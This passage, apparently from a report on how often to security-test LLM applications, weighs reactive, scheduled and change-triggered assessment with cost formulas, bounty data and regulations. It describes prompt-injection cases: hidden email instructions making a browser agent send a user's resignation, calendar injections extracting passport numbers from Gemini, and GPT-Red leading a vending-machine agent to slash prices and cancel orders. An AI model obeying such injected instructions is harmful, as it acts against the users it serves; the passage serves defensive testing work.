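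A filter may block the prompt that exposed an application's excessive permissions, but an attacker who gets another prompt past the filter can misuse the same permissions unless developers also narrow them.

Prompt injection often calls for both kinds of repair. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update to a browser in which a model can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's automated testing had found new attacks, including one that used an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the instructions made the model send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the model against such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. It also advised users to limit the model's access to sites where they are logged in, and to check carefully before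 confirming an action such as sending an email.

OpenAI does not expect the retraining to stop every attack, and writes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*, and advises organisations to concentrate on reducing the impact of attacks. An incident-driven policy that only adds blocked prompts to a filter would not reduce the impact of attacks that get past it. After each report, staff need to ask why the application had the power to do the harm, as well as how the attacker worded the request.

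### Where reports come from

Customers are a useful source because they notice failures that don't look like attacks. Ming and colleagues write that Sangfor learned of new harmful topics mainly through its customers. One customer, a bank, noticed that the filter was letting through requests for help with gambling that were written in ordinary language. Ming and colleagues also tested a rival system that adapts only after a detector flags unusual text. The detector never flagged two of their six test threats, both of which were plainly worded misinformation.

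Researchers may report a flaw out of goodwill, as in the shop's case, or for money. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for each valid finding. One aim of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is to give people a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. Anthropic also pays specialist firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, and they find some that nobody reports.

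In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected hostile prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and several security forums between January and May 2025. After removing duplicates, they had 198 prompts, 43% of them from Discord. They applied 71 transformations to each prompt, such as translation or an emotional appeal, and sent the results to nine commercial models.

Only 2.0% of the attempts clearly succeeded, with rates for individual models between 0.6% and 4.1%. A separate analysis in the same paper gives success rates of 11% to 17%, which are hard to reconcile with these. Few techniques carried over from one company's models to another's, since only 16.9% of the transformations succeeded more than 2% of the time on several model families. A prompt from a forum may therefore not work on the shop's chatbot. The shop must test it there, which could take well over a hundred attempts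 at a success rate of 2%.

Gasmi and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of forums, but their study supports this only indirectly. Because they took a single snapshot and did not follow prompts over time, they could not measure how much earlier a company would learn of an attack. They also tested models outside of applications. A forum prompt that works on a bare model may fail in an application with its own instructions and filters, or it may do more damage there because the application has tools.

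### Bounties and hired testers

Unlike a company that hires testers for their time, a bounty programme pays only for results. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome bounties and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox bounties, averaging roughly $1,200 and $3,000 per bounty. Finifter and colleagues concluded that both programmes compared favourably in cost with hiring full-time security researchers.

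In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to get forbidden answers about chemical, biological and similar weapons from a language model protected by filters. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in the week-long contest and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total to four teams, one of which found a single jailbreak that worked on all eight levels.

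If each participant had spent only one day on the contest and charged $1,000, the same effort would have cost $339,000. Most were paid nothing, so they, rather than Anthropic, bore the cost of unsuccessful attempts. The $55,000 also leaves out what Anthropic spent on running the contest and fixing what it revealed. HackerOne runs bounty programmes commercially and has reason to present them well.

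The shop couldn't count on a similar bargain, because Anthropic is famous, its prizes went up to $20,000, and hundreds of people wanted to beat its filters. A little-known chatbot may attract nobody. Bounty hunters also choose where to look, and they usually work from outside. A hired tester can read the order tool's code, inspect its database permissions and tell the shop which parts they checked without finding anything. For flaws in the code or permissions, a few days of a tester's time may be worth more than an open prize.

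### False reports written by machines

Bounty programmes take time as well as money, because someone has to read every report. Language models have made it easy to write a detailed, professional-looking report about a flaw that doesn't exist. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025, about 20% of submissions to the bounty programme for cURL, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, were worthless machine-written text, and only about 5% were valid. In January 2026, cURL's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the programme would end, to remove the incentive for poorly supported reports.

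This is a serious objection to a policy that relies on reports, but machine-written text seems to have been only part of the problem. About 75% of the reports were invalid for some other reason, so rejecting every report that staff recognised as machine-written would have raised the valid share only from 5% to a little over 6%. Staff may have missed some machine-written reports, so the true share of these could be higher.

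Ending payments removes the incentive to submit good reports as well as bad ones. Another response is to screen out reports that appear to be machine-written. Ding and colleagues object that this tests a report's origin rather than its accuracy, and that an honest researcher may well use a language model to write up a real flaw. They argue for using software to test whether the reported flaw exists.

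The owner of an LLM application may find this easier than cURL's maintainers did. Many reports consist of a prompt and a claim about what the application does with it, and a script can replay the prompt on a test copy a few dozen times before anyone reads the report. Anthropic's bounty programme uses a set of test queries, which gives its staff a common standard for judging claimed jailbreaks. It also requires researchers to apply for an invitation. That should keep out most junk reports, but the shop would still need an open address for people like the researcher who found its flaw by chance.

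A replay can also mislead staff, because a model asked for someone else's order may invent one. The reporter will then believe that the chatbot has leaked a customer's data. Staff can tell whether it did by checking whether the tool ran and whether the order exists. If 5% of reports are valid, as at cURL, and each report takes half an hour to judge by hand, the shop spends ten hours for every real flaw. A script that cut the time per report to three minutes would reduce the total to one hour.

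## The case for assessment on a fixed schedule

A company that waits for reports before making repairs will miss weaknesses that nobody notices or reports. Scheduled tests can find these. Thefts through the shop's order-lookup tool might never prompt a complaint, but a tester who enters another customer's order number will find the flaw.

A schedule also limits the exposure window. If tests were perfect, yearly testing would leave no flaw undiscovered for more than a year. Real tests miss flaws, but repeated tests are less likely to all miss the same one. If each test independently has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that four tests all miss it is about 6%.

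A fixed date also keeps more urgent work from crowding out the test. A broken checkout page needs attention today, while a test of the order tool can always wait another week. Without a date, somebody has to find a reason to start the test. Once the shop has booked a tester for 1 December, a manager who wants the time for something else has to cancel the booking and explain why.

Waiting for an incident before acting can also make incidents harder to notice. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* describes a simulation of organisations that invest in incident response only when the number, severity or cost of incidents reaches a set level. Their problems came partly from the delay in building up the capability and partly from a feedback loop that left managers unaware of the risks. For example, a company with few people watching its systems may notice few incidents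 and conclude that it needs no more staff. A simulation can show that such a loop is possible, but not how common it is among companies.

### How often to test

Testing more often costs more but leaves flaws open for less time. A short calculation gives the interval with the lowest yearly cost. It has the same form as the formula that businesses use to decide how much stock to order at once, and it needs six quantities:

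- c is the cost of one test.
- T is the interval between tests, in years.
- r is the number of new flaws that appear each year.
- h is the average harm that one open flaw does in a year.
- p is the detection probability.
- f is the share of flaws that the company can fix once it finds them.

If each test costs c and tests run every T years, testing costs c/T a year. The cost of exposure depends on how long each flaw stays open. A flaw that appears at a random moment stays open for half an interval, on average, before the next test. If each test has probability p of finding the flaw, finding it takes an average of 1/p tests, which adds 1/p − 1 full intervals. The average time open is therefore T × (1/p − 1/2), which is half an interval with a perfect test and one and a half intervals if p is 0.5.

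Multiplying this wait by the number of fixable flaws a year and by the yearly harm from each gives the avoidable cost of exposure. Adding the cost of testing gives the total:

Yearly cost = c/T + r·h·f·T·(1/p − 1/2)

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T* = √[c / (r·h·f·(1/p − 1/2))]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test costs the shop $30,000, four new flaws appear each year, and each open flaw does an average of $60,000 of harm a year. Most flaws may do no harm, and the average would still be $60,000 if one open flaw in ten led to a $600,000 loss each year.

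If the tests find everything and the shop fixes everything, the best interval is six months. The shop then spends $60,000 a year on tests and loses $60,000 a year to flaws that are waiting for one. Changing the detection probability or the share of flaws fixed gives different answers:

| Flaws found by each test | Flaws the shop fixes | Best interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 6 months | $120,000 |
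| 50% | 100% | 3.5 months | $208,000 |
| 100% | 38% | 10 months | $74,000 |
| 50% | 38% | 5.6 months | $128,000 |

An organization should test more often if its tests are weaker, because each flaw takes more attempts to find, and less often if it fixes fewer of the flaws it finds, because finding a flaw achieves nothing if it stays open. When tests are weak and few flaws get fixed, the two effects nearly cancel out, and the best interval is again close to six months.

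The $74,000 in the third row is low only because it excludes the cost of flaws that the shop never fixes. About two and a half of the four new flaws each year stay open, and each continues to cost $60,000 a year. No testing schedule reduces that loss, so the shop would gain far more from fixing the flaws it finds than from changing when it tests next.

Better tests can also be worth more than frequent ones. With tests that find half the flaws, the shop's lowest cost is $208,000 a year. If tests that found every flaw were available at twice the price, the shop would test every eight and a half months, at a total cost of about $170,000 a year. A perfect test would be worth up to $90,000, three times the price of the weak one.

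The shop doesn't need precise estimates to use the formula. Because the interval depends on a square root, misjudging the harm by a factor of four changes the interval by only a factor of two. Testing twice or half as often as the ideal raises the yearly cost by only 25%. With perfect tests and repairs, testing once a year would bring the shop's total yearly cost to $150,000, compared with $120,000 at the ideal interval.

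### Compared with waiting for reports

Now suppose the shop runs no tests and fixes each flaw when someone reports it. If reports take six months on average, four flaws a year, each costing $60,000 per year while open, cost $120,000 a year, the same as the best schedule with perfect tests. Waiting is cheaper than that schedule only if reports arrive sooner. If tests find only half the flaws, waiting is cheaper as long as reports take less than about ten months. A company that can buy only poor tests therefore has more reason to rely on reports.

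The average delay can be much longer than the typical one. Suppose people report four-fifths of the flaws after three months on average, and nobody reports the rest before the shop retires the chatbot three years later. The average flaw then stays open for almost ten months, and waiting costs $192,000 a year. The shop would do better with perfect tests every six months, even though people report most flaws quickly.

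That conclusion assumes that unreported flaws do as much harm as reported ones. If they go unreported because no attacker has found them, they do no harm, and waiting costs only $48,000 a year. The choice between scheduled assessment and waiting therefore depends heavily on whether unreported flaws are causing harm that nobody has noticed.

The shop can also combine the two policies. The formula leaves out reports that arrive from outside between tests, so a company that gets such reports would test too often if it followed the formula. Suppose each open flaw has a constant chance of being reported, with an average delay of six months. Adding a perfect yearly test would then cost $30,000 and reduce the harm from $120,000 to about $68,000. The total of $98,000 is lower than under either policy alone, and testing about every ten months is close to ideal.

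The formula also assumes that flaws arrive steadily. If most of them arrive with new releases, a test right after a release will remove them sooner than one on a fixed date.

Another assumption is that the tests are independent, so that a flaw missed in one year has the usual chance of being found in the next. In practice, the same testers may repeat their mistakes. If they examine the shop's web code every year but never its model, they will find flaws in the code on the first attempt but will never find those in the model. An average detection probability of 50% would hide this. More frequent tests of the same kind would not help, so the shop would need different testers or methods.

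Finally, the formula assumes immediate repair. If each repair takes two months, the flaws in the example do another $40,000 of harm a year. The best interval stays the same because the delay adds the same amount no matter when the test takes place. The delay also adds that amount to the cost of waiting for reports.

### Evidence from hospitals

The closest large body of data on acting before or after a breach comes from US healthcare. *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared security investments made before a breach (proactive) with those made after one (reactive). The sample covered 2,386 organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

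The investments were security products such as firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection. Kwon and Johnson used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate of security failures. They found that proactive investments were associated with lower failure rates and were more cost-effective than reactive ones.

When they measure investment in money, Kwon and Johnson estimate that each unit of proactive investment lowered the failure rate by about 4%, while reactive investment had no detectable effect. According to Temple University, proactive investments were also associated with smaller breaches and lower costs for notifying the people affected.

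In Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (2013), Johnson interprets the result as evidence against a reactive approach to security. He acknowledges its supporters' argument that threats keep changing, so money spent in advance may go on dangers that never materialise. He answers that an organisation learns by looking for its own weaknesses and can then invest where it is most likely to fail. This is close to the argument for paying for a test to get information instead of waiting for an attack to reveal it.

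Kwon and Johnson also found that proactive investment was less effective under external regulatory pressure. When investment was measured in money, the reduction per unit fell from about 4% to about 1%, although this difference is less certain than the main result. Temple University suggests that an organisation under pressure may concentrate on meeting the rule instead of analysing its own threats.

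The same analysis gives a reason not to dismiss regulation. Before counting the effect of investment, the failure rate under regulation was only about a fifth of the rate without regulation, so regulated organisations may have had less to gain from each additional investment. Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution* reports a related finding by Johnson and Kwon that compliance improves protection among the worst hospitals. They add that organisations get far more from their security spending if they regularly update and periodically review a security plan.

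Those reviews are the closest thing to a schedule in this research. The main study concerns security products bought before LLM applications existed, and it doesn't compare assessment dates. The organisations it studied also chose when to invest. Kwon and Johnson adjust for this statistically, but well-run hospitals may invest early and also avoid breaches for other reasons. The study therefore provides more support for acting before a breach than for any particular way of doing so.

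In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and identified 938 breaches. Hospitals with more security technologies suffered more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The results barely changed when they compared investments and breaches in different years to test whether breaches were causing hospitals to buy more technology.

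Their explanation is that some hospitals adopt a practice substantively, building it into their daily work, while others adopt it symbolically, mainly to satisfy outsiders. Among the symbolic adopters, more security technology was associated with a breach risk that grew over time. Among the substantive adopters, the risk rose at first and then stayed roughly level. The two groups had almost the same estimated chance of a breach in 2005, but by 2013 it was 38 percentage points higher for the symbolic adopters.

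Angst and colleagues couldn't directly observe which hospitals were symbolic adopters. Their model sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their breaches changed over time, and they then checked which traits predicted membership. As they had expected, small, old, for-profit and faith-based hospitals were more likely to be in the worse group. They had expected the same of teaching hospitals, but these were more likely to be in the better group. "Symbolic" is therefore an interpretation of a pattern in the breaches. It also probably applies to few hospitals. Only 121 had a breach in 2013, so a group with a risk at least 38 percentage points higher could hardly have contained more than about 320 of the 5,882 hospitals.

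The two studies also count breaches differently. For 2005 to 2010, Kwon and Johnson identified 234 hospitals with at least one breach, while Angst and colleagues identified 515. Angst and colleagues suggest their count is higher because they included every hospital in a health system when its parent organisation had a breach. Most hospitals in their sample used a database that identifies patients across the whole system, so a breach at the parent could well affect all its hospitals. However, their count includes hospitals that may have done nothing wrong themselves.

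Discussing the earlier result, Angst and colleagues suggest that proactive investment helps only substantive adopters. Two other studies are consistent with this. In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) found from data on 243 hospitals that compliance did not affect actual security in operationally mature organisations. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, which covers 260 US-listed companies over eight years, concludes that investing in security measures may not prevent breaches unless the company is also more aware of the threats.

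An organisation can adopt a scheduled test symbolically too. The shop might hire the cheapest tester each December, file the report for its auditor and leave the order tool unchanged. In the formula, p and f would both be low. The schedule would do nothing to protect the shop's customers, and it might reassure managers who would otherwise have worried.

### A minimum for everyone

Kwon and Johnson found that proactive investment had a larger effect across whole states than within single organisations, and took this as evidence that one organisation's security helps others. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) describes one way this could happen. It simulates 5,000 companies facing 50 ransomware gangs, which lock victims' data and demand payment to release it.

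In each round, a company can invest in security, buy insurance or do neither, and it picks whichever option it expects to cost least. Each gang picks 100 companies at random and attacks those that look profitable, if it can afford to. Hastings and Sethumadhavan set many of the starting values from industry data. For example, companies begin with an average 28% chance of stopping an attack, which is about what they would get by spending 1% of their resources on security.

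In the model, two-thirds of each round's security spending has no value after that round, and the rest loses 40% of its value every round. A company that stops investing soon has little protection, so this decay plays much the same role as new flaws do in the interval formula.

Without any rule, most companies chose to do neither, and average protection quickly fell almost to zero. The gangs collected ransoms from weak companies and used the money to attack stronger ones. In all 100 runs, the companies ended with nothing, even though each had made the best choice it could with the information it had.

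Hastings and Sethumadhavan then required every company to spend a minimum share of its resources on security in each round:

| Minimum spending | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Companies lose everything, mostly to ransoms and the cost of recovery |
| 1% | Companies still lose everything, mostly to spending on security |
| 2% | Attacks soon stop, and companies keep a sizeable part of their wealth |
| 3% to 5% | Attacks soon stop, but companies spend more than they need to |

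Companies spent less on security overall with a 2% minimum than with a 1% minimum. With the 1% minimum, the gangs survived by attacking small, weak companies, and everyone else had to keep paying for protection over hundreds of rounds. With the 2% minimum, average protection passed 70% within about ten rounds, while the gangs were still too poor to attack such well-defended companies.

A company that saves money by waiting for attacks before assessing its application may also be financing the next attack on someone else. This is an argument against letting each company choose when to assess. The weakest-link model of Böhme and Moore cannot represent this effect because it has only one defender.

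The 2% figure deserves less confidence than the mechanism. Real companies have not lost everything to ransomware, and Hastings and Sethumadhavan do not claim that the model closely matches reality. They also kept the companies' wealth from growing in these runs. When they let it grow by 1% or more per round, with no minimum, the companies grew faster than the gangs could rob them, even though their protection fell to zero. They caution against reading too much into the runs with growth, but the 2% figure is still a weak basis for choosing a number because it depends on companies never making a profit.

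The mechanism also depends on attacks being expensive, as they are for ransomware gangs. Using figures on the Conti gang, Hastings and Sethumadhavan estimate that such attackers spend about a dollar for every three they collect. The mechanism applies less well to LLM applications, because someone can type hostile prompts into a chatbot for almost nothing. The simulation also concerns company spending, and a company could meet a spending minimum without ever running a test.

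### What the rules require

Some rules set a minimum frequency. PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, requires yearly internal and external penetration tests, according to WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*. An internal test starts from inside the company's network, as if an attacker had already got in.

The yearly test is a minimum. PCI DSS also lets an organisation design its own controls if they meet a stated objective. For penetration tests, that objective is to verify defences "as frequently as needed to address evolving and new attacks and threats". A company facing new attacks every month would struggle to argue that one test a year meets that objective.

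In February 2018, the PCI Security Standards Council began requiring service providers that separate card data from their other networks to test that separation every six months instead of every year. Under the interval formula, halving the interval makes sense if new flaws do four times as much harm. That could be true of service providers, because a failure at one may expose the customers of many shops.

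The Council published the current version of the standard, 4.0.1, in June 2024. It invited comments on that version between 3 June and 20 July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, so a later version could change the intervals again.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial companies since January 2025. It requires them to test, at least once a year, all systems and applications that support critical or important functions, according to *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. A bank's LLM application would come under this rule if it helped staff approve payments, but probably not if it only gave out branch opening hours.

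Significant financial companies must also carry out threat-led penetration tests, in which testers use intelligence about real attackers to plan an attack on the company's core systems, including live ones. Article 26 of DORA, reproduced in the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test at least every three years and lets the authorities change the frequency for a particular company. The first round is due by 17 January 2028, according to DORA TLPT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing, explained*.

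The longer interval fits the formula if threat-led tests cost much more than ordinary ones. With perfect tests and repairs, a three-year interval would be ideal for the shop only if each test cost about $1.1 million. Under DORA, the cheaper yearly tests also continue in between, so firms don't rely on one kind of test.

These rules differ from others in how they decide when an assessment is due:

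| Rule | When an assessment is due |
|---|---|
| PCI DSS, penetration tests | At least every 12 months, and after a significant upgrade or change |
| PCI DSS, service providers' separation of card data | At least every 6 months, and after any change to the separation |
| DORA, systems behind critical or important functions | At least every year |
| DORA, threat-led tests | At least every 3 years, unless the authority sets another frequency |
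| University of South Carolina's standard | Every year, and after significant changes |
| UK code for the cyber security of AI | Tests before the release of a major update; regular reviews of threats, with no set interval |

None of these provisions makes an attack or a vulnerability report the trigger for a test. A company that tests only after receiving a report would therefore break any of the first five rules that applied to it, however well it responded to each report.

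A single interval cannot suit every company. The yearly rules set minimums, so a company that would benefit from testing every six months can do so, and the extra cost falls on companies that need fewer tests. A company whose ideal interval is two years pays 25% more than its lowest possible cost if it must test every year, and one whose ideal is four years pays more than twice its lowest cost. The owner of a chatbot that answers questions only from public help pages could easily be in the latter position.

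If a regulator also counts the harm to customers, and this quadruples the total harm from each flaw, the best interval between tests is half as long. Yearly tests would then be best for society, even though they look wasteful to a company whose own best interval is two years.

Some of the rules are also meant to prevent symbolic testing. PCI DSS requires testers to be qualified and independent, which should raise the detection probability. According to the FMA, DORA requires companies to prioritise and fix the weaknesses they find, which should raise the share of flaws fixed. If a rule sets only a date, the company decides who does the testing and which flaws to fix.

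The rules with fixed intervals protect payment cards, financial services and a university's systems, and they cover an LLM application only when it is part of one of these. The UK code is the only one in the table specific to AI, but it is voluntary and ties testing to major updates rather than fixed intervals.

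## The case for assessment whenever the system changes

A fixed schedule spaces tests evenly, even if the risk varies from month to month. Proponents of change-triggered assessment argue that most new weaknesses arrive with changes, so each change should trigger a test. The shop's order-lookup tool was dangerous from the day it went live on 1 March, but it wasn't tested until 1 December, nine months later. If the shop then changes nothing for a year, the next December's test can find only flaws that the first test missed or weaknesses to attacks that were unknown a year earlier.

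Suppose, as in the interval formula, that four flaws appear each year and a perfect test costs $30,000. The best fixed schedule cost the shop $120,000 a year. If all four flaws arrive with two large releases and the shop tests before each one, it pays $60,000 for the tests and loses nothing to open flaws. Testing before every release would cost $120,000 a year with four releases and $1.56 million with weekly releases. A company that changes its application often therefore needs a much cheaper test for routine changes.

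### Changes that should start a test

| Change | Example at the shop | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier offers a new model | All known attacks, because the model may refuse different things |
| Instructions | Staff reword the system prompt to sound friendlier | Attempts to override the rules |
| Tools | The chatbot gains a tool for handling returns | New attacks written for that tool, alone and combined with older tools |
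| Permissions | The order tool's database account can now alter records | What a successful attack could change |
| Retrieved documents | The chatbot starts reading customer reviews | Hidden instructions, and documents the customer should not see |

Rewording the instructions warrants a test because a single instruction can matter more than the choice of model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, hid attacks in a calendar event that Google's Gemini 2.5 model read for a user. Their most effective attack extracted the user's passport number in 94.6% of cases. When they added a warning not to reveal private information, the rate fell to 6.2%. Deleting that warning would make the attack about 15 times as successful. Moving it may also matter, since in tests on the previous model, a warning placed after the retrieved text worked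 much better than defensive instructions placed before it.

Changes can also interact. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, rates changing the model and prompt at the same time as the riskiest kind of update, and recommends testing each change separately before testing them together. If the shop changes both at once and attacks start to succeed, it won't know which change to reverse.

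### A release check, step by step

Suppose the supplier offers a new model in September. The shop's staff set up a test copy of the whole application, with invented customers and orders, and run stored attacks against it. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a similar check that uses examples from the developers' own use of the product, unusual cases from internal trials, and hostile queries written by the team. The test software records every step the application takes as well as its reply. The shop needs both because the chatbot might fetch a stranger's order and then decline to show it, and the reply alone would not reveal that it had fetched the order.

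The list of attacks should grow as new attacks are reported. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for Gmail, Docs and its other Workspace products. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether they already have it, classify it and assign it to someone. Software then generates variants. Google uses some of these to train its filters and keeps the rest for testing, so that a filter can't score well just by recognising its training examples.

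The shop has 39 stored attacks, including June's scam request and several help articles with hidden instructions. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that a success rate from one session may not recur in the next, and suggest repeating the run to get a benchmark. The shop therefore tries each attack 15 times, for 585 attempts. About 2% (12 attempts) succeeded against the current version, and 5.3% (31 attempts) succeed against the new model. The shop had set a limit of 23 successes, so it blocks the release.

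Under the rule in *AgentAssay* (2026), a new version is released if it clearly passes, blocked if it clearly fails, and referred to a person if the result is inconclusive or the tests covered too little of the application. The shop should also block a version if the order tool returns a stranger's address even once, regardless of its average test score.

Staff read the 31 conversations and find that the new model more often obeys instructions hidden in help articles. They add a warning after the retrieved text and run the whole set again. They should not rerun the check without a repair, because a version with a true failure rate of 5% has about a one-in-seven chance of passing any single run and more than a one-in-three chance of passing at least one of three.

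*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tests a release check on a ticket-routing system. The researchers deliberately damaged the system's prompt and ran each damaged version on 60 tickets from each of two datasets. Removing key safety rules cut the share of tickets that met the policy by 97 percentage points in one dataset and 93 in the other, and the check blocked both versions. A subtler fault cut the share by 8 points and 2 points, and the check blocked those versions too. The first kind of damage should be easy to catch, but 2 points is about one ticket in 60, so a check that blocks on so small a difference may also stop many harmless releases.

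None of these stored attacks would have revealed the shop's order-tool flaw in March, because they were written before the tool existed. For each new function, someone has to work out what an attacker might want from it and try to get it. A tester given the order tool would probably enter another customer's number within minutes. Software can help, but 78% of respondents to a 2026 survey by the testing company Cobalt said fully automated scanners had missed critical vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds*.

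### How many attempts a check needs

The shop's 585 attempts come from a standard formula for comparing two rates. To use it, the shop must choose the smallest rise it wants to detect and how often it is willing to be wrong. Here it wants to detect a rise in attack success from 2% to 5%. It tests at the 5% level, which means that if the two versions are equally secure, the check reports a difference in only 5% of comparisons. It also wants 80% power, which means that if the rate has really risen to 5%, the check detects the rise four times in five. The number of attempts for each version is

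n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95] ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power, and the part in square brackets measures the random variation in the two results. Detecting smaller rises takes far more attempts. The costs below assume an invented price of 10 cents per attempt, which includes the use of a second model to judge the reply.

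| Smallest rise to detect | Attempts per version | Cost per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 | $382 |
| 2% to 5% | 585 | $59 |
| 2% to 10% | 135 | $14 |

The shop can reuse the old version's results if neither that version nor the list of attacks has changed, so it usually pays only for the new version's tests. With weekly releases, checks that can detect a rise to 5% cost about $3,000 a year, a tenth of the price of the December test. Long conversations with many tool calls could cost several times more. Staff time may be the larger expense, since reading 30 failures at five minutes each takes two and a half hours.

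A small team can test less after minor changes. It might run 135 attempts after rewording a greeting, and keep the full 585 and a human tester for a new model or a new permission. It can also stop testing as soon as the new version exceeds its failure limit. A version that fails 10% of the time would reach 24 failures after about 240 attempts. The ownership check is ordinary code, so one request with another customer's order number is enough to test it.

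However, repeating each attack more times doesn't make up for a short list of attacks. By trying each of 39 attacks fifteen times, staff learn a good deal about those 39 but little about any other. The average can also hide a problem. If one attack that never worked begins to succeed a third of the time, it adds only five failures to the total, and the new version could still pass. Staff would notice the change if they also looked at the results for each attack.

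### Changes in security between model versions

Recent studies show that a new model can respond very differently to the same attacks. Most of the largest published differences are improvements. Shi and colleagues tested 1,799 prompts containing injections they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks.

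They then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. In TAP, the most effective method, a language model repeatedly rewrites the hidden instructions according to how close the last attempt came to succeeding. In actor-critic, one model proposes an attack and another suggests improvements. Beam search adds random pieces of text and keeps those that make success more likely. They used each attack to try to extract a passport number through an email or a calendar event.

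| Attack | Tool | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor-critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

Google's training had included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool. The improvement against TAP was much smaller for the calendar tool. The shop's supplier has probably never trained on the shop's order tool either, so the supplier's published results may not apply to it. These tests attacked the models without the other safeguards in Google's products, so the rates would differ in use.

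OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a similar improvement. One kind of injection, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran these tests itself and had trained GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks from its own automated attacker.

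*JailMeter* (2026), which covers 11 jailbreak methods and 12 Llama and GPT models, also finds that attacks generally succeed less often on newer models. However, Gasmi and colleagues conclude from their forum prompts that a newer model is not automatically more secure. One reason, according to Shi and colleagues, is that a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's better.

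Studies show that language models' coding ability and the security of the code they write can improve at different rates. For one study in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), researchers collected code for nine online-shopping tasks from nine AI platforms, in three versions between November 2023 and March 2025. In the final phase, every platform produced working code for every task after requests for revision, but the number of vulnerabilities did not fall consistently.

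The evidence supports retesting after a model change, but it doesn't show that upgrades usually make applications less secure. A company that refuses every upgrade to avoid new flaws may keep a model that is easier to attack.

### How developers test deployed agents

Large developers look for new attacks without waiting for a release. Google DeepMind (2025) says searching by hand is too slow when models change so quickly. Shi and colleagues describe automated attacks that run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Attackers can afford similar methods, since creating a highly effective injection against the smaller "Flash" version of Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

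OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent that clicks and types for users in its Atlas browser. The attacking model tries each injection on a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would respond, including its reasoning. The model revises the injection several times before settling on a final attack. OpenAI says this method found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in external reports. Some led the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps.

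GPT-Red, OpenAI's later attacking model, learned by competing against a group of defending models. Training rewarded it for successful attacks and rewarded the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. OpenAI then tried it on an AI-run vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

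These programmes combine all three triggers. OpenAI uses GPT-Red before release to train new models, but the Atlas update in December 2025 followed the discovery of a new kind of attack on a product already in use. OpenAI also feeds attacks it sees in the wild into the same process. A small company can't train its own attacking model. It benefits when its supplier does, but it still has to test its own tools and permissions, which the supplier doesn't know about.

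### How often companies test their releases

Most companies test their software's security much less often than they change the software, according to Aikido Security's 2026 report *State of AI in Pentesting*. Aikido sells security testing, so it gains if customers test more often. For the report, the research firm Sapio surveyed 200 security leaders and 200 engineering leaders at cloud-based organisations in the US, the UK, Belgium, France and Germany. Of these, 76% said they deploy significant changes at least weekly, but only 21% check security on every release.

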